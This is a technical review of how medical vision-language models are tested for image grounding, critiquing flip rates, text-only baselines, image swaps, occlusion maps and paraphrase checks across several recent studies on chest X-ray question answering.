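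The released LLaVA-Rad has the lowest flip rate on PadChest and the highest Dangerous share, while the released MedGemma has the highest flip rate and the lowest Dangerous share. The correlation between the two measures is -0.89 across all ten rows. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this the consistency–safety paradox and argue that a hospital screening models by accuracy, flip rate and confidence would tend to select the most dangerous ones.

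The paper proposes a five-step checklist for anyone deploying such a model. The evaluator computes the flip rate, runs the text-only baseline, sorts the cases into the four quadrants, reports the whole distribution alongside the usual averages, and flags any model with more than 50% of its cases in the Dangerous quadrant. The baseline requires one extra run per question. Seven of the ten rows exceed the 50% threshold.

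### How much of the correlation is built in

Every Dangerous case is consistent, so the Dangerous share cannot exceed one minus the flip rate. A model that flips on 81.7% of questions can have at most 18.3% of its cases in that quadrant, however little it uses the image. Part of the correlation therefore follows from the definitions.

Suppose that for every model the same share $u$ of answers stayed the same without the X-ray, and that this had no connection with whether an answer flips. The Dangerous share would then be

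$$D = u\,(1 - F)$$

where $F$ is the flip rate. The points would lie on a falling straight line and the correlation would be exactly -1, even though every model relied on the image equally often. A correlation of -0.89 is compatible with a real trade-off, but it is also roughly what one would see without any.

The last column of the table avoids this problem because it includes the answers that flip, and the concern still holds for MedGemma. On MIMIC, the unchanged share rises from 55% in the released model to 65% after the targeted fine-tuning and 81% after the full one, as the flip rate falls from 43% to 20% to 4%. On PadChest, the unchanged share rises from 43% to 72% to 79%. Fine-tuning for consistency therefore increased the total share of image-independent answers, rather than only moving existing ones from the Worst quadrant to the Dangerous one.

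LLaVA-Rad is a counterexample. On MIMIC, fine-tuning lowered its flip rate from 30.8% to 21.8% and its unchanged share from 79.5% to 67.9%. Its Dangerous share also fell, and its Ideal cases rose from 3 to 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that this model partly breaks the pattern, though elsewhere they write that the paradox holds across both model families and both datasets. On PadChest, the same fine-tuning raised the flip rate from 1.5% to 25.4% while the unchanged share fell.

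When the unchanged share is used for all ten rows, its correlation with the flip rate is still strong, at about -0.83. It weakens to about -0.49 without two PadChest rows, the released MedGemma and the released LLaVA-Rad. The ten rows are also versions of only two underlying models, so they are far from independent.

The MIMIC sample is also small. MedGemma's rise from 55% to 81%, or from 54 to 79 of 98 cases, is too large to attribute to chance. Its rise from 54 to 64 cases after the targeted fine-tuning and LLaVA-Rad's drop from 62 to 53 of 78 cases are less certain. If the samples in each pair are treated as separate, ordinary sampling error could explain both differences.

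PadChest has more cases, but they appear to have been picked for instability. The released model's flip rate on them is 81.7%, while *PSF-Med* reports 42.4% for the same model on 3,812 PadChest questions. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports 13.6% on a balanced set of 250. Sadanandan and Behzadan also describe the PadChest cases as a flip bank, and in *PSF-Med* they use almost the same name for a set of MIMIC cases that they picked because MedGemma-4B had changed its answer. If they picked the PadChest cases using the released model's own flips, any later version would look more consistent on these cases even if the training had no effect.

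The result in the other extreme row also depends on the set-up. LLaVA-Rad flips on 1.5% of PadChest questions in *Consistent but Dangerous* and on 58.2% in one of the tables in *PSF-Med*, which counts flips by the same any-paraphrase rule. The two papers use different questions and extract answers differently. *PSF-Med* searches the generated text for words such as "present" or "absent", whereas *Consistent but Dangerous* compares the probabilities of yes and no directly. Both figures are probably correct under their own conditions, but the 1.5% is hardly a fixed property of the model.

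### A flawless reader that fails the test

Imagine a program that reads every X-ray correctly, gives the right answer under every paraphrase, and answers yes when it has no X-ray. On the PadChest questions, its flip rate would be zero and its accuracy 100%. The right answer is yes in 81% of cases, and in those cases the program would give the same answer with or without the image. Because its answers are also consistent across paraphrases, all of these cases would fall in the Dangerous quadrant. The checklist would therefore flag the program, despite its perfect accuracy, because 81% exceeds the 50% threshold.

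If the program instead guesses "no" when the image is missing, its Dangerous share falls to 19% and it passes, although it reads X-rays as well as before. For any program that reads every X-ray correctly, the Dangerous share equals the accuracy of its guesses without the image.

A second program can just as easily produce the opposite error by answering yes whenever it receives an X-ray, without examining it, and no when it receives none. Its answers are all stable, and they all change when the image is removed. The table gives the results for these cases on a test set in which 81% of the correct answers are yes.

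| Program | Answer without an X-ray | Accuracy | Ideal | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless reader | Yes | 100% | 19% | 81% |
| Flawless reader | No | 100% | 81% | 19% |
| Flawless reader | Declines to answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Says yes to any X-ray | No | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Says yes to everything | Yes | 81% | 0% | 100% |

The test correctly flags the constant-answer model in the last row, but the program in the row above also ignores the content of the X-ray and gets a perfect result. Balancing the labels would reduce that program's accuracy to 50%, but all of its cases would still be Ideal. On a balanced set, a model that reads every X-ray correctly and gives the same guess whenever the image is removed would have half its cases in the Dangerous quadrant, exactly at the threshold.

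Real models differ in what they answer without an X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, declined to answer every question about the presence of a finding once they removed the image. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered, saying yes 30.5% of the time, and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. MedGemma-1.5-4B said yes only 8.1% of the time and kept 42.4%. By this text-only test, MedGemma looks much more dependent on the image than Qwen. However, when the researchers showed each model another patient's X-ray with the opposite label, the two changed 53.5% and 48.4% of their correct answers, a much smaller difference.

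Accuracy without the X-ray also depends on how the image is removed. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with visual noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer these three models gave was "no". They kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers, all on questions where "no" was right. Qwen3-VL-32B kept nearly two thirds of its correct answers with no image, but at most about two fifths with a meaningless one. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that accuracy after removal reflects a system's default answer and the mix of labels, and does not reveal how the system uses an X-ray.

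This does not show that the models in *Consistent but Dangerous* are sound. The released LLaVA-Rad was 82.6% accurate on PadChest, close to the 81% that a program would get by always answering yes, and in *PSF-Med* Sadanandan and Behzadan mark its PadChest results as affected by a degenerate bias towards yes. LLaVA-Rad resembles the constant-answer model far more than the flawless reader. Comparing accuracy with the label mix distinguishes those two programs, and the Dangerous share adds little to that comparison.

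Sadanandan and Behzadan anticipate part of this objection. They report that for the full fine-tune of MedGemma, all the PadChest cases whose correct answer was "no" were Dangerous, against 52% of those whose correct answer was "yes". For the targeted version, the figures were 76% and 49%. A model that said "yes" to everything would not produce this pattern. But a model that guesses from the name of the finding could default to "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, and such guesses are very accurate on these questions. The comparison does not address this possibility.

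### Why the Ideal answers are mostly wrong

On PadChest, MedGemma's Dangerous answers are more accurate than its Ideal answers, the reverse of what the names suggest. The Ideal answers are right in 6.2% of cases for the released model, 26.1% for the targeted version and 1.5% for the full version, while the Dangerous answers are right in 96.2%, 99.6% and 54.7%. Sadanandan and Behzadan say the Dangerous answers are so accurate because "yes" is the right answer to 81% of the questions, and they warn that this accuracy makes the shortcut harder to detect.

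There is a simpler reason why the Ideal answers do so badly. A yes/no question has two possible answers. If the model's answer changes when the image disappears, one of the two is right and the other is wrong. Within the Ideal quadrant, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy with the X-ray} = 1 - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The same equation holds for the Fragile quadrant. When the model's guess from the wording is nearly always right, an answer that changes because of the X-ray is nearly always wrong. The released MedGemma's Ideal accuracy of 6.2% means that its answers without the X-ray were right in 93.8% of the same cases.

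We can use this equation and the published counts to calculate how accurate each model would have been on the whole PadChest set without any images.

| Model | Ideal answers right | All answers right, with X-ray | All answers right, without X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, released | 6.2% | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma, targeted | 26.1% | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma, full | 1.5% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
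| LLaVA-Rad, released | no cases | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% |

The released MedGemma would have scored about 98% without the X-rays, but scored 42.3% with them. Always answering yes would give 81%, so the model must have been using something more in the questions. One example in the study asks about any acute abnormality. The correct answer is no, and the targeted version says no with or without the image. In this test set, the wording of the question is almost enough to determine the answer, as in the worked example of a hundred questions. A model that read every X-ray correctly, but gave the same answers as the released MedGemma when the image was removed, would have 98% of its cases in the Dangerous quadrant, almost the same as LLaVA-Rad's 98.5%.

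The X-ray changed MedGemma's answers but rarely improved them. In 492 of 861 cases, the released model gave different answers with and without the image, and its answer with the image was right in only six of those. In the full fine-tune, all cases where the right answer is "no" are Dangerous, so the right answer must be "yes" in all 133 Ideal cases. In 131 of these, the model said "no" with the X-ray and "yes" without it.

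The fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad has the largest Ideal share on PadChest (29.9%), which Sadanandan and Behzadan mention in its favour, but all 219 answers in that share are wrong.

Image reliance is therefore much weaker than grounding, because it requires only that removing the whole image makes some difference, for better or worse. A model that shows no image reliance may still have used the image, since it can read the correct answer from the image and reach the same answer by a lucky guess without it. *Consistent but Dangerous* acknowledges that its binary test can miss a model that uses the image to adjust its confidence without changing its answer.

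The same caution applies to a breakdown by finding. For the targeted version of MedGemma on PadChest, 95.7% of the cases about degenerative changes in the spine were Dangerous, compared with 80.4% of those about an enlarged heart and none of those about infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung). Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model must use the image for findings that need precise localisation. Perhaps it does, but in their own example of an infiltrate question, the model correctly answered yes without the X-ray and incorrectly answered no with it.

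### Confidence does not reveal the problem

A common safeguard is to send uncertain answers to a person. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether this would catch Dangerous cases, measuring uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $c$. For a yes/no question entropy is highest, about 0.69, when both answers have a probability of one half. Across the PadChest models combined, Dangerous cases had lower average entropy than Fragile ones. A filter on uncertainty would therefore remove many of the cases in which the image affects the answer and let the others through.

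The comparison with Fragile cases makes the result look more surprising than it is. An answer that flips under a paraphrase usually lies near the decision boundary, where entropy is high by definition. Comparing Dangerous with Ideal cases would be fairer, because both are stable.

Lotfinia and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They took correct answers about findings that a radiologist had marked on the X-ray, blacked out the marked region and noted which answers changed. Qwen3-VL-32B's average original confidence was 82.3% for the answers that changed and 93.5% for those that did not. MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-4-26B showed smaller gaps in the same direction. High confidence is therefore no evidence that a model used the image. The gap doesn't prove that the models gave their confident answers without using the image, because low-confidence answers are easier to change.

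Wu and colleagues give the clearest figures because they measured confidence when the relevant evidence was certainly absent. Their models' average confidence was 0.871 with the real image. It fell only to 0.790 without an image and rose to 0.901 with a random image from a different case. Accuracy dropped from 76.2% with the real image to 54.4% without an image and to 56.0% with the wrong one.

### The replies from swapped and black images

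Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their text-only test in three further ways, covering all 4,497 combinations of model and case.

They first measured how far the probabilities of yes and no moved when they removed the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The divergence averaged 0.12 for Dangerous cases and 1.14 for Ideal ones. In one Dangerous example, the probability of yes is 0.07 with the X-ray and 0.18 without it, a divergence of about 0.05. In a Fragile example, it goes from 0.07 to 0.79, a divergence of about 1.21.

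This is weak support, because a case counts as image-reliant only if the probability crosses one half, which usually takes a larger shift. The measure is more useful for ruling out a technical fault. For the released LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, the average divergence was 0.26, and only 0.5% of cases had a divergence below 0.01. The X-rays were evidently reaching the model and shifting its probabilities, but hardly ever far enough to change the answer.

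The second check used a black image. The answer stayed the same in 97% to 100% of Dangerous cases, so the result does not depend on removing the image entirely. But this check does not answer the objection about the flawless reader, because a program that answers yes without an X-ray may well also answer yes when given a black image.

Swapping the images gives a better answer. For each case, Sadanandan and Behzadan substituted five X-rays chosen at random. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of Dangerous cases kept their answer, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal cases. If one in five of the substitute X-rays showed the finding in question, a flawless reader would keep only about a fifth of its yes answers. So unless the findings were very common among the substitutes, most of the Dangerous cases in these models were probably not correct readings that happened to match a guess.

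At the upper end of the range for Ideal cases, reached in at least one configuration, about three quarters of the answers that changed when the image was missing did not change when it was replaced with another patient's X-ray. Those answers depended on the presence of an X-ray and very little on which patient it came from, like the program that says yes to any X-ray. Random swaps are also limited as a test because the substitute may or may not show the finding, so the right answer after the swap is unknown. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore used substitutes with known labels.

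## Testing whether an answer depends on the evidence

An evaluator who swaps in an X-ray with a known label knows what the new answer should be, but one who removes the X-ray does not. Several other tests lie between these two. The table lists six, roughly in order of how much a good result proves. The last one also shows where in the image the evidence is.

| Change to the image | What a grounded model should do | How a grounded model can still look bad | How an ungrounded model can still look good |
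|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Decline to answer, or guess | Its guess matches the right answer | It gives one answer to any image and another to none |
| Replace it with a blank | Decline to answer, or guess | Its guess matches the right answer | It responds only to brightness or the amount of detail |
| Shuffle its patches | Lose the answers that depend on layout | A single patch shows the whole finding | It uses the layout but not the finding |
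| Swap in a random image | Answer for the new image | Both images have the same right answer | It responds to some other difference, such as the scanner |
| Swap in a similar image with a different right answer | Give the new right answer | The new image has the wrong label | It uses a feature that accompanies the label, such as a chest drain beside a collapsed lung |
| Hide one region | Change its answer only if the evidence was there | The evidence is also visible elsewhere | The cover itself changes the answer |

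### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with medical images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA set. The same model looks far more dependent on images in one set than in the other, probably because many JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone.

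They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image, such as "What is the diagnosis?" Each has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both scored 37.7% without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, both models fell to 20.0%. The right answer was still on the list, so the models had apparently been relying on the original combination of options, perhaps because the published questions were in their training data.

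GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions because it usually refused to answer, which is a sensible response to a missing image. Refusing lowers one component of the paper's overall robustness score and raises another. The first deducts points for accuracy lost when the image is removed, so a model that ignored every image would get full marks on it. By its formula, GPT-5 gets 0.93 and GPT-4o gets 0.88. The second deducts points for above-chance accuracy without the image, and GPT-5 gets 0.78 while GPT-4o gets the maximum of 1.

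In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about non-existent images without telling them that the images were missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. A model's description of visual details is therefore poor evidence that it used an image.

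For four models and six benchmarks, they also calculated a mirage score,

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}} \times 100\%$$

The models' averages were between 70% and 80%. This ratio is not corrected for chance. On yes/no questions, such as those from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model that read every image correctly and guessed at random when given no image would still score 50%.

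The wording of the request also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that when a model answers as if an image were present, it uses patterns that it does not use when told to guess. Whatever the reason, a text-only baseline that tells the model the image is missing can understate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

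For their most extreme result, they fine-tuned a small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from the training set of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions. The result shows that a model can come top of this benchmark using only the wording of the questions and options. It doesn't show that the image models ignored the X-rays, because fine-tuning gave the text-only model practice on questions written in the same way.

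As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images. With images, the three models scored 61.5% to 68.8% on the full set but 15.4% to 23.2% on the remaining questions, about what random guessing would achieve.

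These figures probably overstate the problem. If three models guessed independently and at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a test set that contained no shortcuts. On the remaining questions, any answer that stays the same without the image must be wrong, which can push a model's accuracy below chance. The researchers advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

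### Blank images and shuffled patches

The imaginary program says yes to any X-ray and no when the X-ray is missing. A blank image can expose this shortcut, because the program still says yes if it treats the blank as an X-ray.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, replaced images with a plain grey one to test whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses the image when it judges the position of one object relative to another. Each judgement was a choice between two opposites, so chance was 50%. For left or right, accuracy was 82.6% with the real image and 50.7% with the grey one, as expected of a model that uses the image. For above or below, it was 69.8% with the real image and 70.3% with the grey one, because the model had a strong tendency to answer "above" whatever the image showed. For front or back, it was 31.6% with the real image and 46.3% with the grey one, because the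 model used the image but tended to reverse the two directions.

A test that only counts changed answers would treat the left–right and front–back results alike. Checking whether accuracy rose or fell distinguishes them, and would also have shown that X-rays made MedGemma's answers on PadChest less accurate.

Shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them at random, which preserves fine texture and overall brightness but destroys the layout. On a chest X-ray, it would disrupt a judgement about heart size much more than one about a nodule small enough to fit in a single square. It can also disturb answers that hardly depend on the image. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, shuffling lowered accuracy on "above or below" questions from 69.8% to 60.5%, although the grey image had made no difference.

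### Putting another image in its place

Replacing the image with a similar one that has a different right answer avoids the main weakness of random swaps. The evaluator can then require the new right answer, so a model that changes its answer arbitrarily will often fail.

Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM questions. They searched the web for images that matched one of the wrong options, checked them by hand and swapped them in without changing the text, which made that option correct. The last column below follows from the two before it.

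| Model | Right with the original image | Right with the substitute | Right with both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 28.3% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 0% |

They take the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models rely on brittle associations between images and labels, but acknowledge that the substitute images may be harder to interpret. The figures also show that the four newer models use the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer for both images in a pair. That answer could be right for at most one of them, so the model's two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%. If both averages cover the same pairs, GPT-5 must have been right on both images in at least 35% of them. A model that uses only the text would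 score zero on this measure, called paired correctness.

### Four models under the same tests

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, ran four models through several of these tests on the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical sets. Three of their metrics are

$$\text{Visual Reliance Score} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

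$$\text{Visual Benefit Rate} = P[\text{right with the real image, wrong with none}]$$

$$\text{Visual Hallucination Rate} = P[\text{wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one}]$$

where Acc is accuracy. A grounded model should score high on the first two and low on the third.

The base model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two existing versions of it were trained further with reinforcement learning, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. The fourth model, CORAL, is a version that Zafar and colleagues trained themselves.

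| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | No image | Reliance score | Hallucination rate | Same answer when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 12.8 | 14.0% | 51.8% |
| Trained on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 10.5 | 16.5% | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 10.0 | 13.3% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 16.5 | 6.0% | 69.8% |

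Which model appears to depend most on the image varies by test. With no image, the base model loses 22 points of accuracy, while the version trained with images loses only 4. With a blank image, all four models lose between 11.5 and 13 points. With a shuffled image, CORAL loses the most.

The published Visual Benefit Rates (22.0%, 9.3%, 4.0% and 12.5%) do not help to settle this. Each rate equals accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with no image. Under the formula, this could happen only if no wrong answer became right when the image was removed. That is unlikely, because these models corrected between 6% and 16.5% of their answers when the image was merely shuffled. The published figures are therefore probably plain differences in accuracy.

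A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect Visual Hallucination Rate of zero, because its answer is never wrong with one image and right with the other. A low rate can therefore mean either that the model uses images well or that it rarely responds to them.

CORAL's training pairs each image with a similar one that has a different recorded answer. For each question, the reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{right on the real image}\} + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}\{\text{different answer on the similar image}\}$$

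The second term rewards a changed answer whether or not the new answer is right. Suppose the right answer is yes for the real image and no for the similar one. A model that answers no to both is right once and scores 0, while a model that answers no for the real image and yes for the similar one is wrong both times and scores 0.5. Rewarding the right answer to each image would avoid this, but only if the labels fit the question. The recorded answers may belong to different questions, and some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so in some cases the right answer may not have changed.

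CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the base model (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5), and its Visual Hallucination Rate was 8 points lower. Its reliance score also rose, but the rise could be due to chance. Its largest accuracy gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, which supplied some of its training images. Although training rewarded CORAL for changing its answers between images, it kept the same answer on 70% of shuffled images, compared with 52% for the base model.

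In the published figures, CORAL's higher reliance score comes entirely from a drop in the Visual Hallucination Rate, the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. This rate is 14.0% for the base model and 6.0% for CORAL. Adding it to the reliance score gives the share of questions that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one. That share is also lower for CORAL, at 22.5% compared with 26.8% for the base model, which on its own would have reduced CORAL's reliance score.

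Comparing the models' full replies instead of their extracted answers would have made three of the four look almost perfectly sensitive to the image. These three write out long reasoning that is almost never word for word the same twice, so they repeated their full reply on at most 0.3% of shuffled images, although they kept the same final answer at least half the time. CORAL writes short answers and repeated its full reply on 61.5%. Zafar and colleagues write that the two measures rank the models in opposite orders and that the raw text would have favoured CORAL. This is inconsistent with their own table, in which CORAL keeps its response most often on both measures. Extracting the answers reduces its gap to the base model from about 61 points to 18.

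A separate experiment without CORAL replaced each image with its nearest match in the dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may make little use of medical images, or the nearest scan may often have the same right answer.

### Hiding one region at a time

Replacing the whole image cannot show which part of it matters. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided each chest X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covered them in turn with grey. For each patch they recorded

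$$\delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{covered}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model favours its answer. A positive $\delta$ means that the patch supported the answer. They compared the resulting maps with attention heatmaps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of the image and which developers increasingly present as explanations.

The two kinds of map were almost uncorrelated. On PadChest, the correlation was -0.10 for the released MedGemma-4B, -0.17 for its full fine-tune and -0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It was +0.14 for LLaVA-Rad, but only 0.5% of that model's occlusion effect fell inside the boxes radiologists had drawn around the findings. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. With correlations this close to zero, a heatmap is almost no help in identifying which regions affected the answer.

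A test that every model fails might itself be faulty, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays. The classifiers' heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, which shows that the comparison can detect a heatmap in the right place. But the classifiers differ less from the vision-language models than the paper's summary suggests. One classifier's map peaked inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 points above the shuffled control, while a gradient-based map from one of the MedGemma fine-tunes did so in 39.7%, 17.1 points above its control. The published occlusion correlations include no classifier, so that part of the protocol lacks this check.

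Hiding the annotated region also works without heatmaps. The same paper compares how far the margin falls when the radiologist's box is covered with how far it falls when a random area of the same size is covered. For CheXagent, the difference was 0.57 on VinDr-CXR but 0.04 on PadChest, where it could be due to chance. The model apparently uses the annotated region on VinDr-CXR but not on PadChest. Blurring the box instead of greying it out raised the VinDr-CXR difference to 0.69, so the grey cover did not create the effect.

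A grounded model can still fail this kind of test. A large effusion spans many patches, so hiding one leaves plenty of evidence, while a finding smaller than a patch may not stand out on the map. Hiding an object also does not make it absent. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a photograph contained an object that was there. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes 96% of the time with the original photograph, 90% when they blacked out the object along its outline and 74% when they covered it with a black box. The yes answers after the object was hidden are not clearly wrong, because the outline may give the object away and something may well still be behind the box.

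Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object each question asked about with an unrelated one, which changed the right answer to no. Qwen3-VL-32B still said yes 35% of the time, and the rates for the six models they tested ranged from 27% to 63%. They attribute these yes answers to the surrounding scene, such as a baseball field that makes a glove seem likely.

### Whether strange images reveal anything about normal use

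Training sets contain few blank, scrambled or partly covered images. A model's response to them might therefore be due to their unfamiliarity, and be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary images.

Good evidence supports this objection. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs with small squares blacked out. When half the squares were black, its answers shifted towards classes such as maze and crossword puzzle, so it seemed to be classifying the pattern of squares. A vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, mostly kept its answers or gave related ones when the researchers deleted patches instead of blacking them out.

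In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report that a classifier changed its answer from tumour to healthy when they covered irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour was still visible. Removing an image completely can also produce a different response from degrading it. When Lan and colleagues let models answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-32B gave that answer for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise but never when there was no image.

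A default answer to strange inputs distorts the results in a predictable way. A model that always says no to meaningless images, like several that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, will seem to rely on the X-ray whenever its original answer was yes, and to ignore it whenever its original answer was no. An evaluator can look for this by comparing how often each answer occurs before and after the change. Sridhar and colleagues measure the shift with

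$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of each answer across the test set. They reduce it by fitting a simple correction to the model's output scores, so that its answers to masked images match its answers to the originals. In a test of evidence, this correction might also hide changes that occurred because the evidence was gone.

Another approach is to make the altered input less strange. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) leaves the image unchanged and replaces the model's internal representation of one object with the average over the whole image. This keeps the values within the range that the model normally processes.

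The most direct check is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement. Liao and colleagues tried five, including a real photograph from another question of the same type. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with each replacement.

| Judgement | Real image | Grey | Black | Noise | Shuffled | Another real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
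| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| Front or back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 48.9% | 45.7% |

The other real photograph is the most important comparison because it is an ordinary image, and its results are within two points of the grey image's on every row. The objection therefore fails for this model and these questions. It is stronger against the comparison by Zafar and colleagues. There, the removal test makes the base model look far more dependent on images than the version trained with images, but the blank test shows almost no difference between the two.

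## When a paraphrase changes the question

An evaluator who replaces one X-ray with another has to know the right answer for the new image. An evaluator who rewords a question also has to know the right answer to the new version, but this is easier to overlook because a consistency score is calculated as if the right answer stayed the same. If the rewording changes the right answer, a model that correctly changes its answer is counted as having flipped. A semantic-preservation check is meant to remove such paraphrases before anyone counts flips.

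### Who pays for a faulty paraphrase

Suppose that 5% of paraphrases reverse the right answer by accident, that each question has five paraphrases, and that the faults are independent of each other. A perfect reader changes its answer on every faulty paraphrase and on no others. Under the any-paraphrase rule, its flip rate is the same as that of a model that flips at random on 5% of paraphrases:

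$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 22.6\%$$

The constant-answer model has a flip rate of zero. So does a model that answers from the disease's name, as long as the faulty paraphrases keep it.

The size of the penalty depends on the counting rule. If each paraphrase counts separately, the perfect reader's flip rate is 5%. Faghih and colleagues use a majority-based mismatch rate. Under that rule, leaving ties aside, the perfect reader has a mismatch only if at least four of the five paraphrases are faulty, which would happen in about three of every 100,000 questions.

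Most readers are not perfect. Let $r$ be the chance that a model changes its answer to a yes/no question on a valid paraphrase, and let $q$ be the share of faulty ones. If the model handles reversed questions equally well, it changes its answer on them with probability $1-r$. Its measured flip rate per paraphrase is then

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,(1-r) = r + q\,(1-2r)$$

The added term $q(1-2r)$ is positive whenever $r$ is below one half, and it is largest for the best model. With $q$ at 5%, a model with a true rate of 2% has a measured rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true value, while a model with a true rate of 20% has a measured rate of 23%. These two models stay in the right order, but a model that ignores the change in wording gets no added term, so faulty paraphrases improve its standing relative to every model that responds to the change.

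Measuring accuracy on the paraphrases doesn't help if the evaluator copies the label from the original question. A model that understood every question perfectly would still lose five points for correctly answering the paraphrases that changed the question.

A loose paraphrase may still have the same right answer as the original question for a particular image. "Is there a large pleural effusion?" and "Is there a pleural effusion?" are different questions, but their right answers differ only for X-rays that show a small effusion. The share of non-equivalent wordings is therefore an upper limit on the share that lower a good reader's score.

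### Why similar wording is not enough

The easiest checks compare the two texts. The table shows the results of three checks on five possible rewordings of "Is there a pleural effusion?" Word overlap, as Faghih and colleagues define it, is the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter question. The word list consists of "rule out", "exclude", "absent" and "no evidence of", which Sadanandan and Behzadan give in *PSF-Med* as signs that a question asks about absence.

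| Rewording | Valid? | Word overlap | On the word list? | Each implies the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pleural effusion be identified? | Yes | 40% | No | Yes |
| Can pleural effusion be ruled out? | No | 40% | Yes, if the list covers "ruled" | No |
| Is there fluid in the pleural space? | Yes | 60% | No | Yes |
| Is the chest free of pleural effusion? | No | 60% | No | No |
| Is there a large pleural effusion? | No | 100% | No | In one direction only |

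If the X-ray shows an effusion, a model that reasons correctly will answer yes to the original question and no to "Can pleural effusion be ruled out?" Yet this rewording shares exactly as many words with the original as the valid paraphrase "Can pleural effusion be identified?" does.

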